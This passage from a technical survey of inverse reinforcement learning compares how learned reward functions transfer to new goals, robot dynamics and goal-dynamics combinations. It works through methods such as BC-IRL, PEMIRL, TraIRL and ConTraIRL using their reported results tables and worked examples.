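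Grana's annotators mark when something goes wrong within a stage. If the robot drops the screw, progress on that stage falls to zero, but the six completed stages still count. The formula assumes that those stages stay completed, so it can't record a wing falling off while the robot looks for the screw.

### When the order can vary

An image can also look like success when the robot has failed. If the task is to put an object in a drawer, closing the empty drawer produces much the same final image as completing the task. RoboLongR keeps a memory of the whole episode and trains on demonstrations with their segments rearranged, such as opening the drawer, closing it and then placing the object. The target reward is zero from the first misplaced segment onwards.

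On 18 simulated tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND. Success fell to 24.3% without the rearranged demonstrations and to 28.9% without the memory. The advantage over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites and 4.2 on tasks whose parts can come in any order. Chen and colleagues note that the rearrangement can penalise valid orders. For example, if the demonstrator put the plate on the table before the fork, the training may treat the reverse order as a failure, even though it is also valid.

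STDR has a similar weakness, and Yang and colleagues describe it as less suitable for tasks whose stages can be swapped. Grana takes the list of stages as an input, so a user can supply a different order without changing the network, but they have to know that order in advance. If the arm must touch red or green and then blue, a single "touch red or green" stage might be enough. If it must touch blue unless a cancel signal comes on, the right list depends on an event during the run. Something outside the reward model would then have to switch lists, whereas a reward machine needs only one extra transition.

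## Testing recovered rewards on new goals and new combinations

Agents trained on rewards from REDS learned tasks that did not appear in its training videos. How much such a result proves depends on what changed between training and test, and on what expert information the learner received about the new task.

### What a transfer test can change

The table lists four kinds of change, with the rules that researchers typically follow for each.

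| What changes | Example | Trained in the new setting | Expert data from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start or goal positions | Reach for points further away than in the demonstrations | A new policy | None |
| Dynamics | Run with a different leg disabled | A new policy | None |
| Goal | Push a mug to a new place | A new policy, after inferring the goal | One or more demonstrations |
| Pairing of a known goal with known dynamics | Walk forwards using only the front leg | Reward and policy together | Some of the states in one demonstration |

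In all four cases the learner can practise in the new setting, and the researchers score it by the true reward.

Reacher's state includes the target's position, so a single reward function should work for every new goal position. A new goal that the state doesn't show is a different test, because the observer needs some evidence of what the expert is aiming for.

Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics in their maze and damaged-ant tests, as Venuto did in tests with altered ants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's limit ε on lost reward applies to such changes, and they consider ε = 0 unrealistic with a finite number of demonstrations.

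Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that fits a reward in its own environment to demonstrations from an expert with different dynamics. Compared with a learner whose expert has the same dynamics as itself, it loses at most

γR · d / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest absolute reward and d measures the difference between the two dynamics. To find d, one adds up the differences in the probabilities of the next states for each state and action, and takes the largest total. Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and d = 0.1, which means that at most 5% of the probability has moved to other states. The bound is then 9, although no policy could lose more than 10. With deterministic dynamics, changing where a single action leads makes d = 2 and the bound 180. The bound is therefore of no use for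 an arm with a longer link, where nearly every action leads somewhere slightly different.

### Success in training is weak evidence

Suppose a fingertip on a line starts at 0.5 and reaches its goal at 0.8 in two steps, after which the run ends. At least three rewards explain this path:

- minus the distance to 0.8;
- 0 at 0.65, 1 at 0.8 and −5 everywhere else;
- 1 for every move to the right.

In the training environment, a policy trained on any of the three rewards will copy the expert perfectly. If the fingertip starts at 1.4 instead, only the first reward guides it to the goal. The second stays at −5 until the fingertip happens to reach 0.8, and the third sends it the wrong way.

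Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, found the same problem on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They learned a reward from an expert whose rear leg was disabled. A policy trained on this reward achieved a return of 4,867 on the same body, 96% of the expert's return. When the front leg was disabled instead, a policy trained on the same reward achieved 533, about 10% of an expert's return on that body.

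Better results in training can accompany worse transfer, so training returns can be a poor basis for choosing a method's settings. Gui and Doshi's method has a setting that controls how smooth the discriminator must be. Lowering it from 10 to 1 raised the returns in both training environments from about 4,400 to about 4,600, but reduced the return in the new environment from 5,835 to 3,228.

### BC-IRL: guidance where the expert never went

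Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that maximum-entropy methods tend to learn rewards like the second one on the line, which are high along the demonstrated path and say little about anywhere else. Their method judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy, score the states it visits with the current reward r_ψ(s), and improve the policy with one step of reinforcement learning.
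2. In the states that the expert visited, compare the improved policy's actions with the expert's. The loss is the average squared difference.
3. Adjust the reward's parameters ψ in the direction that would have made this loss smaller.

Step 3 is possible because the improved policy depends on the reward. In the simplest version, the policy's new parameters are

θ′ = θ + α E[G_ψ ∇ log π_θ(a|s)],

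where α is the step size and G_ψ is the discounted total of learned rewards after action a. The chain rule then gives the effect of ψ on the loss. Suppose the expert moves 0.3 in some state and the improved policy moves 0.1, for a loss of 0.04. If a slightly higher reward further along would have led to a move of 0.12, the loss would have been 0.0324, so the algorithm raises the reward there.

The policy explores during training, so the reward also has to guide it from states that no demonstration covers. The method needs the expert's actions and a learning algorithm that uses the reward directly to update the policy, so it can't use SAC, for example.

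In a simple test with four demonstrations, a point had to reach a goal at the centre of a plane. BC-IRL's reward rose towards the goal from every side, whereas AIRL's was high only along the demonstrated paths. Szot and colleagues then used each method's reward to train new policies from starting positions outside the original range. The final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.36 with exact maximum-entropy IRL, 0.53 with AIRL and 1.04 with f-IRL. AIRL and f-IRL had both scored 0.08 from the original starting positions.

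However, AIRL's reward had the goal almost right, with its highest point only 0.04 from the centre. With three times as much training, the new policy also reached a score of 0.08. AIRL's reward therefore failed mainly because it gave the learner too little guidance, not because its peak was in the wrong place.

The main test used a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints. The 100 demonstrations had goals in a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes that contained the original one. The table gives success rates for new policies trained on each reward and for old policies used without retraining.

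| Side of the cube | Goals inside the original cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 51% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 13% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m | 5% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The two rewards had looked almost equally good on the original goals, at 1.00 and 0.96. AIRL's reward still transferred to the middle cube much better than its policy did, but retraining on that reward brought no benefit in the largest cube. When Szot and colleagues used only positions outside the original range, the results for the largest cube barely changed, at 0.78 and 0.34.

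The arm has one goal in each run, and its dynamics never change. BC-IRL's reward might do worse if the dynamics changed, because the method selects for whatever helps the policy learn in the training environment. For instance, if there were an obstacle, a helpful reward would lead the policy along the free side. The same reward could lead the policy into the obstacle if the obstacle were then moved.

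### Inferring a new goal from one demonstration

When the state doesn't show the goal, the observer can use earlier tasks to interpret a demonstration of a new one. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) does this with a method called PEMIRL, which learns from a mixed set of demonstrations without task labels. One network converts a demonstration into a code for its task, and the reward and policy networks take this code as an input. Training follows AIRL, with an extra term that, as in MH-AIRL, keeps the networks from ignoring the code.

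For a new task, the observer feeds one demonstration to the first network, gives the resulting code to the reward network, and trains a new policy on the reward that network outputs. Yu and colleagues tested this in versions of Fu and colleagues' maze and damaged-ant environments, changing the dynamics after the demonstration.

| What carries over | Return in the altered maze | Return with the damaged ant |
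|---|---|---|
| Policy from one-shot imitation | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| AIRL's reward, one for all tasks | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

Before the maze changed, one-shot imitation scored −6.7 and PEMIRL's policy −7.4, so again the difference appeared only in the transfer test. The maze goals were absent from the training demonstrations. The ant only had to go forwards or backwards, so the ant test provides much less evidence about new goals.

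PEMIRL also has to train in the environments of the earlier tasks. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) gave it a fixed training budget on nine navigation and manipulation tasks, and it succeeded in only 11.0% of runs on average. They attribute this to the amount of training required on all the other tasks.

Their own method, MPG, uses demonstrations of related tasks but practises only on the new one. Its reward is

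d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)],

where d estimates whether the action is what an expert at this task would do, p estimates how far the state is from those the expert visits, and λ is a weight. The second term rewards the learner for getting back to familiar states after a mistake.

MPG succeeded in 81.2% of runs. On a door-locking task, it improved as the number of demonstrations of that task rose from 5 to 25. With 200 demonstrations per task, the gap between MPG and three standard methods narrowed, with MPG averaging 85% on five tasks and the standard methods 70%. MPG trains the reward and the policy together on the new task, so these results don't test whether a finished reward transfers. MPG also learns p from the learner's own movements, so p depends on the dynamics of the environment where it was learned.

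### TraIRL: one reward for several bodies

Gui and Doshi's method, TraIRL, handles new dynamics by learning from experts in two environments at once. A shared encoder compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the state from those numbers. A discriminator compares the experts and the learners in this compressed space. A small reward network takes only the compressed state as input and learns from the discriminator's output, much as in f-IRL.

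For HalfCheetah, one expert had its rear leg disabled, the other had its front leg disabled, and the new body had no disabled legs. For Ant, the experts and the new bodies each had a different pair of legs disabled. Gui and Doshi trained new policies on the learned reward without expert data from the new bodies.

| Reward used for training | HalfCheetah, no disability | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
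|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME, a version of AIRL for several environments | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| I2L, a method for mismatched dynamics | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reached 87% to 91% of the expert's return. The compressed states were most sensitive to forward speed, which suggests that the encoder captured what the experts had in common.

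Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Under its definition, a reward is transferable if the compressed states visited by a policy trained on it in the old environment are similar to those visited by the best policy in the new one. An encoder that maps every state to the same point meets this definition perfectly, but it makes the reward constant and therefore useless. The definition also leaves out the policy trained on the reward in the new environment, which is the one that matters in a transfer test.

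Gui and Doshi also tested a new goal by learning a reward from a Sawyer robot feeding a person, then using it to train the robot to scratch an itch. TraIRL scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the next best method and −1.2 for the expert. But the researchers supplied the new goal themselves by giving every method an added bonus for reaching the itch.

### ConTraIRL: separating the goal from the dynamics

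*ConTraIRL*, by Gui and colleagues, learns separate encoders for goals and dynamics so that it can handle new pairings of familiar ones. Each state has labels for its dynamics d, goal g and stage k. A hand-written rule assigns each state to one of 20 stages using quantities such as joint positions, speeds and elapsed time.

The dynamics encoder Φ_d(s, d) and the goal encoder Φ_g(s, g) each turn a state into a vector of length at most 1. Let z_d(k) be the average dynamics vector of expert states with dynamics d at stage k, and let z_g(k) be the corresponding average for goal g. The reward is

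R(s, d, g, k) = Φ_d(s, d) · z_d(k) + Φ_g(s, g) · z_g(k).

Each term is highest when the learner's vector points the same way as the expert average and has length 1.

Contrastive training trains each encoder to ignore the other factor. If two expert states share the same dynamics and stage, the dynamics encoder's loss is 1 minus the dot product of their vectors, which pulls the vectors together. The training pairs include states with different goals, so the encoder lowers its loss by leaving out anything that depends on the goal. For pairs that differ in dynamics or stage, the loss penalises a dot product above 0.1, which pushes the vectors apart. The goal encoder works the same way with the factors swapped.

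A second loss separates expert states from the learner's states at the same stage, which lowers the learner's reward. The policy then changes to raise that reward again, as in other adversarial methods.

### A grid with missing cells

Gui and colleagues combined three kinds of dynamics with four goals on HalfCheetah. Nine of the 12 combinations had a complete demonstration, recorded without actions, and the other three were targets.

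| Working legs | Run forwards | Run backwards | Walk forwards | Walk backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | Demonstration | Demonstration | **Target** | Demonstration |
| Back only | Demonstration | **Target** | Demonstration | Demonstration |
| Both | **Target** | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration |

In the first row, for example, the target is walking forwards with only the front leg. The dynamics average comes from the other three cells in that row, where experts ran forwards, ran backwards and walked backwards on the front leg. The goal average comes from the other two cells in its column, where experts walked forwards on the back leg or on both legs.

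Suppose that at some stage the dynamics average is (0.9, 0) and the goal average is (0, 0.8). While the learner is running, the encoders map its state to (0.8, 0.6) for dynamics and (1, 0) for the goal, so its reward is 0.72 + 0 = 0.72. If it slows to a walk and its goal vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), the goal term rises to 0.64 and the reward to 1.36. The formula gives this combination a higher reward even if no expert has demonstrated it.

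However, the formula works only if the encoders represent the new combination correctly. Gui and colleagues prove that the learner will match both averages if each encoder completely ignores the other factor and some policy can match both averages at once. In practice, the separation was good but incomplete. From the dynamics vector, a small classifier identified the dynamics 94.8% of the time, but it also identified the goal 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. From the goal vector, it identified the goal 97.1% of the time and the dynamics 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

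### Results with some target states

The learner also received *anchors*, a random 20% of the states from one expert demonstration of each target, together with their stage labels. In a run of 1,000 steps, that would be 200 states, or about ten per stage.

With these anchors, ConTraIRL reached 0.93 to 0.97 of the expert's return on the targets for four simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Swimmer). Successor feature matching reached 0.88 to 0.90, and PCIL, a contrastive imitation method, reached 0.88 to 0.92. Neither of these two methods separates goals from dynamics, so most of ConTraIRL's performance doesn't require factorisation.

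Replacing ConTraIRL's two encoders with a single one reduced its return to 0.27 on Ant, 0.59 on HalfCheetah and 0.58 on Walker2d. ConTraIRL therefore depends heavily on having two encoders, but not every method needs two, since PCIL scored 0.89 on Ant with one. Ignoring the stage when pairing states had a smaller effect, reducing ConTraIRL's return to between 0.82 and 0.90.

Another test, in Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that help people, combined three goals (feeding, giving a drink and scratching an itch) with ten positions for a pillar that the robot's arm had to avoid. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of runs on unseen combinations, successor feature matching in 31%, PCIL in 25% and TraIRL in 4%. This is the best evidence for separating the factors, although "dynamics" here refers to the pillar's position, not the physics of the arm.

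### Results without them

Gui and colleagues then reduced the number of anchors on HalfCheetah. The table gives returns on the targets as a share of the expert's.

| Share of target states | ConTraIRL | PCIL | Successor feature matching | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

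ConTraIRL's advantage is clearest at 10%, where it still earns about half the expert's return. With no anchors, it fails as completely as the others, even though it still has the nine demonstrations and the rule for combining the two factors. Gui and colleagues explain that a familiar goal and familiar dynamics can together produce states absent from the source demonstrations, and the encoders have no basis for placing these states correctly. They say transfer without any target data is outside the scope of their work.

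The Swimmer results also suggest how much the anchors contribute. Swimmer has only three source demonstrations, each with different dynamics, so no pair of them has the same dynamics but different goals. The dynamics encoder learns to ignore the goal from such pairs, which only the anchors can supply here. Swimmer still has the highest score of the four bodies, 0.97.

ConTraIRL also trains in the target environment. It trains a policy for every source and target in the same loop as the encoders, whereas BC-IRL and TraIRL finish learning the reward first. ConTraIRL's scores are therefore more comparable to MPG's than to those of a standard transfer test. A run took 8 to 26 hours on a desktop computer for the four bodies, and 38 hours for Assistive Gym.

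The method also depends on the labels. Gui and colleagues recovered the dynamics labels with 95.6% accuracy by clustering joint positions, but they had to know how many kinds of dynamics there were and try random actions in each environment. They have no method for inferring the stages. Writing the stage rules takes considerable knowledge of the task, and the rules differ between bodies so that the same label means the same degree of progress on each.

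When the goal stays fixed and only the dynamics vary, the two encoders bring no advantage. TraIRL scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the four bodies, and ConTraIRL scored 0.97 on all of them. TraIRL is the simpler choice here because it needs no stage labels and, in its original tests, transferred well without expert data from the new body.

### A new order is also a new combination

The goals in ConTraIRL's tests were directions, speeds and assistive tasks, not sequences. In principle, its stage labels could provide the memory that the red-then-blue task requires, as stage numbers do in rewards learned from video. But whoever wrote the stage rule would need to know that red comes first, and would have to write a new rule for blue-then-red. The old averages for each stage might then no longer apply.
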